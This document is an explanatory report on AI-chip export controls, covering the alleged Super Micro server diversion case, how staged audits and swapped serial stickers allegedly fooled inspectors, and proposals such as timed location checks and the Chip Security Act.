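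Outside the countries with a license requirement, the trail still stops being compulsory after the first export. A data center in Japan can sell the same server to an ordinary Japanese company without filing anything in Washington, so reports under Section 743.10 would not show the sale. Even in Malaysia, only a transaction triggers a report, so BIS would have the same record for a server that sat in its rack for three years and one that was smuggled out in the first week.

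The last flight should leave a record in Malaysia. The Japan Times' *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (2025) reports that since July 2025 the country has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice. Exporters must also tell the ministry if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the chips. The permit requirement gives Malaysian officers a legal reason to hold an undeclared server, which they would lack if only American law applied. But a smuggler can skip the application or declare the server as something else, and the missing permit then helps only after someone has found the server.

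Nobody holds all the information in this example. The manufacturer knows the serial numbers, BIS knows the buyer and the quantity, and only the Malaysian companies know about the resale. The reports also arrive late. The distributor's report on the December shipment is due 25 days after the server leaves, and an exporter covered by Section 743.2 can have up to two months, while a cargo flight from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen takes about four hours. The reports may help BIS stop a buyer's later orders, but they will rarely help it recover chips that have already shipped.

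### What an end-use check is

In an end-use check, officials visit the user named in the paperwork. BIS makes some visits before deciding on a license, to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. Others, called post-shipment verifications, take place after delivery. The officer asks to see the goods, compares them with the export records and looks for signs that the company is using them.

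The missing serial numbers matter most in this comparison. If the record lists 64 servers of a certain model, an officer who counts 64 will find nothing wrong, even if the company borrowed half of them from another site. With a list of serial numbers, the officer could notice that some of the servers belonged to a different buyer. The officer could also pick a few servers at random, ask the operator to open them, and compare the board numbers with the manufacturer's records, which would catch a genuine case with no processors in it.

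American officers cannot enter a foreign data center without permission, so checks depend on the host government and the company. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong said that it can facilitate US checks on companies there. It had already done so in June 2025, for an on-site post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. The visit is therefore evidence that the two governments can cooperate on a company already under suspicion, but it is little evidence of how often officers visit companies that nobody suspects, where routine checks would matter.

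BIS can add a company to its Unverified List if it cannot confirm that the company is genuine. American sellers must then obtain a written statement from the company and cannot use license exceptions to supply it. Under BIS's October 2022 policy, officials start this process when the host government has prevented a check for 60 days. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days, they start moving the company to the Entity List. A company whose government is willing to block checks could therefore have about four months to move its servers or find replacements before it faced the Entity List's heavier penalties.

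## How diverted servers passed inspections

A criminal case in New York gives the most detailed public account of how on-site checks can fail. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The servers came from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds Nvidia's processors into complete machines. Prosecutors say Super Micro audited the buyer twice, a Commerce Department officer inspected it once, and the defendants rigged all three checks.

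The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer." Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about those two are still allegations.

### The buyer and the missing handover

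In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a company that prosecutors call "Company-1" to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro allegedly assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

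Prosecutors have not named the buyer or its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes the buyer as a Thai company and says the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. If the buyer was Thai and had no Chinese parent, the sale itself needed no license at the time, so no US official had to review it beforehand.

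Super Micro's records would have accurately shown its sale to Company-1. An investigator would need a record of the handover from Company-1 to customers in China, but Super Micro had only the buyer's account of where the servers went. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives supplied false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts as the buyer's orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang, who could overrule the compliance staff and were allegedly part of the scheme, are accused of working to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping to produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was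 buying.

In December 2024, after the Commerce Department asked how Nvidia's chips were reaching China, Nvidia told large distributors, including Super Micro, to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Press reports cited in the City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit against Super Micro, describe this request. It left the checking to companies that earned money from the sales. At about the same time, Super Micro audited Company-1, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" employee to carry out the inspection, according to Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026).

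The pace then picked up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on May 13, 2025. Washington later abandoned the rule. In January 2025, Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May.

### The count of 2,107 servers

Super Micro's second audit, in August 2025, was supposed to be stricter. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. According to Gerut, Sun thought the preparations would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus.

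The audit recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to KEYT, the Super Micro employee responsible for the audit was allegedly elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers. When Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly, Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and began placing new orders within days.

A count like this can show only that the number of objects matches the number on a list. It can catch a careless buyer who has lost track of some servers or sold a few and left gaps, but it doesn't show whether the objects work. The August count was weaker still because the buyer controlled the site and the auditor allegedly saw it only through images that one of the smugglers had sent. Photographs of boxes can't establish which boxes they show or whether the same box appears twice.

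### Serial-number stickers before the Commerce inspection

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported that on December 18, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and others moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. They used some of the same dummies that had been in the warehouses in August. During the inspection Sun allegedly called himself "Michael," said he worked for the buyer's law firm, and answered the officer's questions. The Justice Department's announcement does not include the officer's conclusion.

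The stickers suggest that the conspirators expected the officer to check serial numbers, since they wouldn't have needed stickers to pass a simple count. Asking for serial numbers therefore made the fraud harder, which is some evidence for including them in export reports. But it didn't make the fraud hard enough, because anyone with access to the warehouse could move a sticker from one server to another.

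Better reporting to BIS would not have solved this problem, because a genuine serial-number label on the wrong server would still have matched a list of every serial number sold to Company-1.

### Checking the $2.5 billion

The Justice Department alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The only diverted amount in its announcement is the $510 million from spring 2025. According to the shareholder complaint, the indictment alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth ended up in China. Headlines about the case usually go further and say that the defendants smuggled $2.5 billion in servers.

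A purchase in another case helps to convert these sums into machines. A California dealer whom prosecutors charged in October paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips, according to NDTV Profit, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price the figures come to:

| Figure from the Super Micro case | Value | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1's purchases, 2024–2025 | about $2.5 billion | about 8,900 |
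| Alleged diversion, late April to mid-May 2025 | at least $510 million | about 1,800 |
| August 2025 audit count | about $593 million | 2,107 |

Some of the servers held newer B200 chips, which cost more, so the true server counts in the first two rows are probably lower.

The total is plausible for Super Micro, which had $22 billion in sales in fiscal 2025 alone. Company-1 was its 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, so it must have bought about $2.4 billion more in the following year and a half.

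At the H100 price, the 2,107 servers counted in August account for less than a quarter of the $2.5 billion. They would have had to cost nearly $1.2 million each to account for all of it. The two figures need not match, since Company-1 kept ordering after August and the audit may have covered only some of its purchases. But an auditor could have started from the total and asked the buyer to account for every server it had ever received. Asking would have taken little effort, and the buyer would have needed thousands more dummies or a second set of false records to answer.

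### The pleas and the companies' responses

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to November 12 and reports that he must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him in September 2027.

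Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was postponed to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena, because his lawyer said the company's response could produce documents relevant to the defense (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). His next court date is now May 3, 2027, EconoTimes reported. Chang is still at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

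Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. Super Micro said it had not been charged in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released the day the indictment became public. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was a victim of the scheme. The company cut ties with all three men and appointed a new head of compliance, and its independent directors hired outside lawyers and forensic accountants to investigate. In August the company announced that the investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though Fortune (2026) noted that the company gave few details.

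In 2024, after its auditor Ernst & Young resigned, Super Micro commissioned a review that examined 11 export transactions. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reported that, by the company's account, the reviewer saw no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls and judged the compliance program reasonable. Prosecutors say the scheme was already running that year. The 11 transactions may not have included any with Company-1, and a review of selected sales can establish little about the rest. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer Gerut interviewed, said the indictment described "serious compliance failures."

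In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It set up an in-house export control program during that investigation. Its new compliance chief reports to the general counsel, who reports to Liang. The findings of the current reviews go straight to the independent directors, which is safer when a founder is the accused.

Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November that Super Micro had given only limited help with the ministry's investigation of server purchases, while Super Micro said it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

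Nvidia's main response is that smuggling isn't worthwhile. It says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, CRN reported in *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Losing support raises the cost of running thousands of servers, since processors fail and need replacing. But the buyers in this case allegedly kept ordering, so they must have thought the servers were worth having without support. On November 30 Nvidia announced a compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes.

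### What would have exposed the dummies

The simplest test would have been to choose a server, open it and switch it on. If every server was a dummy, as prosecutors allege, testing one would have been enough. If half had been genuine, seven chosen at random would have included at least one dummy 99 times out of 100. The auditor has to choose the servers, because a buyer with a few real ones can put them on top of the pile.

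Working servers that the buyer had borrowed for the day would still turn on for an inspector. To detect them, the inspector has to check the serial numbers stored in the processors, which don't change when someone moves a sticker.

Starting up servers to check them is slower than counting them. An AI server needs a heavy power supply and strong cooling, which a warehouse may not have, and the inspector needs a technician. If 5% of the servers are missing, the inspector must check a random sample of about 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At half an hour each to unpack, start and read, that takes 30 hours, or about four days for one person. The expense would be trivial for a stock worth over half a billion dollars, but BIS would need many more technically trained staff to do this routinely.

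The inspector would also have to start each machine from trusted software, or the owner could falsify the reading. Even then, the inspection would confirm only that a genuine server was there at the time, and the owner could ship it abroad the same day.

Unannounced visits would make it harder to prepare for an inspection. Staging the August audit allegedly took scores of workers, and the sticker swap happened the night before the officer came, so both depended on knowing the date. A surprise visit would probably have found the wrong labels on the boxes. It would have been less likely to expose the dummies, which allegedly stayed available from August to December and could have sat in the warehouse permanently. US officers also give notice whenever they ask for permission to enter. A sales contract could solve part of this by giving the manufacturer a right to enter at any time, though the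 manufacturer might lose customers to a competitor that asks for less.

Electricity use is harder to fake. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the processors in 2,107 eight-chip servers would draw nearly 12 megawatts at full load, about as much as 10,000 American homes use on average. Meter readings or utility bills would show whether a data center was running a load of that size. Bills are easy to request, and an inspector can ask the utility directly instead of trusting the buyer's copy. But servers in storage use no power. Company-1's were supposedly in warehouses, so a low bill would have shown only that they weren't running. Honest buyers sometimes wait months for a building to be ready, but a company that keeps ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of machines while its old ones sit in boxes should have to explain why.

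An auditor might also have exposed the false leases by calling the landlord or visiting the data center named in the lease. A landlord can lie too, but the smugglers would then have had to recruit someone with a real building and a business to lose.

All of these tests depend on who carries them out. A stricter procedure would have achieved little in late 2024 if Chang could still choose the auditor, or in August 2025 if the auditor stayed away. An outside inspector chosen by neither the seller's managers nor the buyer would cost more than sending an employee, but the price of a single server would cover many such visits.

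### How the scheme came to light

The Justice Department credits the FBI and BIS with the investigation but doesn't say in its announcement what started it. In April 2024, Reuters found tender documents showing that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers from Super Micro and other makers. Those documents don't appear to have identified Company-1. It is also unclear whether the December 2025 inspection raised suspicions or took place because officials already had them. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months later, on March 17, which is quick for a case of this size and suggests that investigators had begun before the inspection.

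The case can also support the argument that audits and records are worth having even if they don't stop diversion, because they force smugglers to leave evidence. A smuggler posing as an honest buyer needs false end-user statements and false leases, then fake goods, then someone willing to lie to a federal officer. Each step involves more people who might talk and creates offenses that prosecutors can prove without finding any chips in China. The indictment relies heavily on these acts of concealment, and Sun's guilty plea covers conspiracies to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Without the August audit, there would have been no staged warehouses and no message to Liaw about the 2,107 units.

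This is a good argument for keeping audits, but it doesn't show that the tracing records exposed anyone. The most damaging public evidence is surveillance video and the defendants' private messages. The audit count matched what the conspirators wanted people to believe, so if investigators had relied on it, they would have had less reason to suspect the buyer. Purchase records were more useful because they show how many servers Company-1 should have had.

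The evidence also came late, since the $510 million in servers had allegedly left about three months before the August audit and ten months before the indictment. Sun's testimony may help convict Liaw in 2027, but US officers have no power to seize the servers in China.

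## Whether a chip can prove where it is

Labels, leases and photographs failed in the Super Micro case because the people holding the servers could fake them. Researchers, and now Congress, want a location check that relies on the speed of light, which nobody can change.

### How a timed reply limits the distance

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back. The server can tell from the signature which chip replied, and nobody could have prepared the answer in advance because the number is new. The server also times the exchange. Brass and Aarne proposed this method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

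Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A chip that replies over fiber to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. That radius includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of China. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least about 26 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply in under 20 milliseconds would show that the chip was in neither place.

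A smuggler can delay the reply or send it by a longer route, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look closer than it is would take a link faster than fiber, such as radio or laser. A relay computer in Malaysia doesn't help either, because it has no copy of the chip's key and would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced data from Moscow to New York over 11,050 kilometers, although the direct distance is about 7,500. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

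IAPS used measured response times to show what a regulator could learn from a server in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo, about 400 kilometers away, responds in about 9.3 milliseconds. That shows only that the chip is within 933 kilometers of the server, but this is enough to rule out China. A chip in Shanghai responds in about 48.5 milliseconds, which puts it within 4,848 kilometers. For the second chip, the regulator can conclude only that the owner hasn't shown it is outside China, not that it is in China.

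Each server therefore gives a circle, and the overlap between several circles gives a smaller region. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data center from its neighbor, so an illegal sale between two companies in the same Malaysian city would go unnoticed.

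The method is harder to use near a border. Taiwan is only about 130 kilometers from mainland China at the narrowest point, so a server on the coast there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

### Faster links and corrupted servers

The limit of 200 kilometers per millisecond applies to fiber. Radio and laser links through air or space approach 300, at which a chip in Hong Kong could reply to a server in Singapore in about 17 milliseconds and one in Hainan in about 13. To guard against such links, a regulator could accept only replies under 13 milliseconds, but more correctly located chips on slow networks would then fail the test. After trying real network times, IAPS guessed that using the speed of light in a vacuum might cause such failures in more than half of cases. Placing servers closer to the data centers would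 reduce them.

Systems that estimate a chip's location are easier to fool than systems that set a limit on its distance. They convert delays into distances using typical internet speeds, so an unusually direct connection makes a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS roughly estimates that companies can lease such connections, known as dark fiber, for $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Attackers can also delay their replies to some servers more than others. In one study that IAPS cites, this moved the estimated location by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

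Export enforcement can mostly avoid this problem because officials only need to know that the chip isn't in China. Either approach fails if someone hacks a landmark server and makes it report false times. In another study cited by IAPS, taking control of a third of the servers shifted a location estimate by about 700 kilometers. That is a reason to use several servers and keep them out of reach of the Chinese government.

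### Satellites, audits and recalled chips

Satellite positioning is far more precise, with errors of roughly 3 to 100 meters. But the receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the regulator has to trust the report. Equipment costing about $200 can feed the receiver a false signal, and the real signals are too weak to reach most chips inside a data center. Europe's Galileo satellites now send authenticated signals that are harder to forge, but using them would require rooftop antennas installed with the owner's help.

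Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares timed replies with methods that need people. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective but too costly to use everywhere, and remote video inspections as less effective because the operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI. It also suggests random returns, in which BIS would name a chip by serial number and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy or similar office. Data centers already replace faulty processors, so removing one is not much of a burden.

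Avellar and Grunewald think the short deadline would help confirm that the chip was already in the country. That seems optimistic for Malaysia, since a cargo flight from Shenzhen takes about four hours and one processor is easy to carry. The smuggler would still have to find the right chip, remove it and get it past two customs services, and each extra request would make this harder.

| Method | What it shows | What a cheat needs | What it misses |
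|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | A region, about 30 km across at best | The chip's key, control of a landmark server, or a link faster than fiber | Chips that are off or offline |
| Satellite positioning | A position within 3 to 100 m | A fake signal | Chips without an antenna |
| Owner's monitoring software | The site the owner has registered | A false entry, unless something else checks it | Machines without the software |
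| On-site audit | The room and its contents | A staged site or a dishonest auditor | Everything between visits |
| Random return | That the owner can produce a chip quickly | A fast way to bring it back | Chips that nobody asks for |

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends timed replies backed by physical inspections. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen found that timed replies cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows. They think advocates have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings, but expect it to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. The evidence supports these modest expectations better than it supports any promise that the world's chips can be tracked continuously.

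### What researchers have tested

Developers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100 using servers rented from Google Cloud, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This is good evidence that the method can run on existing chips and rented infrastructure. But Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, and the demonstration is little evidence of how well the system would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

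The accuracy figures come mostly from research on locating ordinary computers. A later design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on several such studies. It suggests that each server send about 20 pings and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add delay. One 2022 study reached a median error under 100 kilometers. Getting within that distance took 80 servers in Europe, while similar precision took 450 in the United States. These results may not carry over to Southeast Asia, where the networks are different. The note also recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, because a single slow reply could come from a network fault.

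The system would be cheap compared with the trade it monitors. In 2024 IAPS expected a few dozen servers to be enough, costing less than $1 million in total over several years. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate up to $1 million for the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest annual figure is about the price of 45 H100 servers.

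If someone extracts a chip's key, a decoy in Malaysia can sign challenges while the real chip works in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to recognize each processor by tiny manufacturing differences that an attacker couldn't copy as a file. Their program makes parts of the chip compete to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which differs slightly from chip to chip. The server also sends a random starting number that changes the result, so an attacker can't replay an old answer.

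They ran the program on 24 rented H200s, ten times for each of two starting numbers, for a total of 480 runs. Using eight runs as the reference, they matched a new run to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better of two new runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. They caution that they haven't shown the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or move, or that the method can tell many thousands of chips apart.

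Timing is the bigger difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the whole round trip between Singapore and Hong Kong. Tee and Happel recognize that overclocking, or running a chip above its normal speed, could save this much time. Until they shorten the program or can predict its running time very closely, the fingerprint can identify a chip but can't replace the key in a timed check.

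### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced monitoring software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends data on temperature, power use, faults and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service, where the owner can see its processors grouped by site. Nvidia offers the service free, publishes the program's source code so that customers can check it, and says the program can read data but not change the machine.

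The software also performs attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign evidence of its identity and firmware. Nvidia's servers compare the evidence with the expected values, daily or on request. A match shows that a genuine, unmodified chip produced the evidence, but not where the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed developing a check that times chips' replies to its servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia's May description of Fleet Intelligence covers signatures and registered sites but not timed replies, so it is unclear how much of the location data Nvidia measures and how much comes from the customer.

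Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but it can't check their signatures. Attestation therefore leaves out the generation that smugglers have bought in large numbers and that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

The software was optional at first, so it could help honest owners find faulty processors but did nothing to stop smugglers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check shipments (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

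Nvidia gave no start date or list of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company also didn't explain what would happen to a company that refused, or what penalties it would impose. A buyer that says it wants servers for its own use may fall outside the requirement. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 processors. For comparison, one buyer allegedly ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro, which would contain about 71,000 processors at H100 prices.

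Nvidia also has a financial interest in the results, since it could lose a large customer if diversion is found. The CSET paper recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, and that one organization remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That would cover cases where a subsidiary sells a server to the company next door.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

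BIS accepted the idea before Congress took it up. The since-rescinded Diffusion Rule included an authorization for large foreign data centers, and applicants had to be able to show that chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS named timed replies as one possible way to show this, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and allowed exporters more ways to comply:

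- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certification by a company with a US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that it still controls all its chips
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- another method that the Commerce secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence

The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the one-year deadline in the version it approved on March 26, 2026. Within that year, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country, and issue a reporting rule. The rule would require companies to tell BIS whenever the mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

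The reporting duty has become much stronger. The July draft required a report only when an exporter obtained "credible information" of diversion or tampering, which rewards a company that asks few questions. The committee's version requires a report when a chip goes silent without explanation. If thousands of servers sat unused in a warehouse for months, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, they would have to send a signal or their silence would have to be explained.

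Commerce decides which methods to accept, and its choice could undo much of this. It could accept periodic audits, which the Super Micro defendants allegedly defeated. In the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" doesn't require random or short-notice visits. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment. Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to impose them, and under the text it "may" impose them but doesn't have to.

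A week after the Super Micro indictment became public, the committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald call the vote unanimous. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the country needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

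In July senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their version of the annual defense act, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott gave the last approval both bills needed to enter the final package, Eastland reported. Negotiators had made few changes, and the Chip Security Act was still set to accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If Congress passes the package and President Trump signs it in late December, the committee's timetable would give Commerce until late December 2027.

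### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Transformer reported that the proposed tracking law appeared to have fueled their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors (hidden ways into a device) or kill switches (ways to disable it remotely), and that adding them would be a mistake.

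A timed reply can help locate a chip without giving the server access to the customer's data or the power to disable the chip. The server records which chip answered and how long it took. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version, in which the chip starts the exchange, calculates its own region and reveals only that it is somewhere allowed. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can't disable a chip either, even if Nvidia discovers it in China, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

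Supporters overstate the bill's protection against kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, claims that the bill forbids them. The July draft says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Officials therefore couldn't cite the Act as an order to impose one, but it doesn't clearly prevent them from imposing one under other powers, including the conditions BIS can attach to export licenses.

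Foreign buyers also have reason to fear remote shutdown, although nothing in a timed location check itself would disable a chip. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators could eventually disable or slow chips that fail a location check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors, with a check before a chip could connect.

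New firmware could also contain a mistake that hackers exploit, as any update could, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the code. But Nvidia already encourages customers to run a program that reports to its cloud, so it evidently considers that kind of risk manageable.

### Feasibility and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's November announcement make his account more believable than the association's claim. The association's objection is stronger as a claim that nobody has run such a system across millions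 of chips.

The industry argues that buyers who distrust tracked chips will turn to competitors such as Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. No sales figures yet support the prediction that buyers will switch. Nvidia imposed its own tracking requirement on foreign neoclouds a week after reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive, following an 11-day absence and intense pressure from Washington. The decision is weak evidence that tracking is harmless to sales, since Nvidia may have judged that refusing would do it more harm.

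One seller's reaction suggests that customers may accept tracking if it brings faster approval. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get chips. He was more worried that the new licenses would delay buyers who had already passed background checks. The July draft includes a similar trade, asking Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips with approved security mechanisms.

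### Offline chips, stolen keys and chips already sold

Chips can't respond while they are in a crate, so timed replies don't stop diversion between the factory and the data center. Some secure facilities also keep their computers permanently offline. CAIS Action Fund says on-site audits can cover those. That works for a small number of known facilities with a good reason to be offline, but if any buyer could choose audits by declaring its data center offline, smugglers would declare theirs offline too.

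Key theft has a firmer technical basis. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia didn't design its security features to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract the keys. But each chip has its own key, so someone who wanted to hide 10,000 chips this way would have to attack every one. A software flaw that exposed keys without opening the chips would be much more serious. IAPS argues that imperfect security is still useful, just as a spam filter is useful even though some spam gets through. This is reasonable if regulators treat a passed check as evidence, not proof.

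The objection about chips already sold is the hardest to answer. H100s contain suitable keys, so their owners could install the necessary firmware, but owners in China have good reason not to. Owners elsewhere might install it and later restore an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough. The Act would apply to an older chip only when its owner next exported or transferred it legally, so an H100 that reached Shenzhen in 2025 would never have to answer a challenge.

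## What customs officers can and cannot stop

A chip in a crate can't answer a location check, but someone has to carry the crate across a border, where governments have wide powers to open things. To seize a smuggled server, officers need all of these conditions:

- The server passes a checkpoint, such as a port or an air cargo terminal.
- The law there gives the officers power over it.
- The shipment is illegal at that moment, not only later in its journey.
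- Something distinguishes it from the lawful shipments around it.
- Someone opens the crate and recognizes what is inside.

A smuggler has to get past only one checkpoint. Servers are usually too heavy to sneak around checkpoints, so smugglers mostly manipulate the paperwork, labels and route.

### How the United States checks outbound cargo

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is best known for checking imports, but it can also hold exports. The law firm Torres Trade Law says many exporters learn this only when a notice of seizure arrives. CBP's export work includes examining documents, inspecting outbound cargo and detaining suspect shipments, according to *Audit of CBP Export Control Activities*, a 2007 Homeland Security review.

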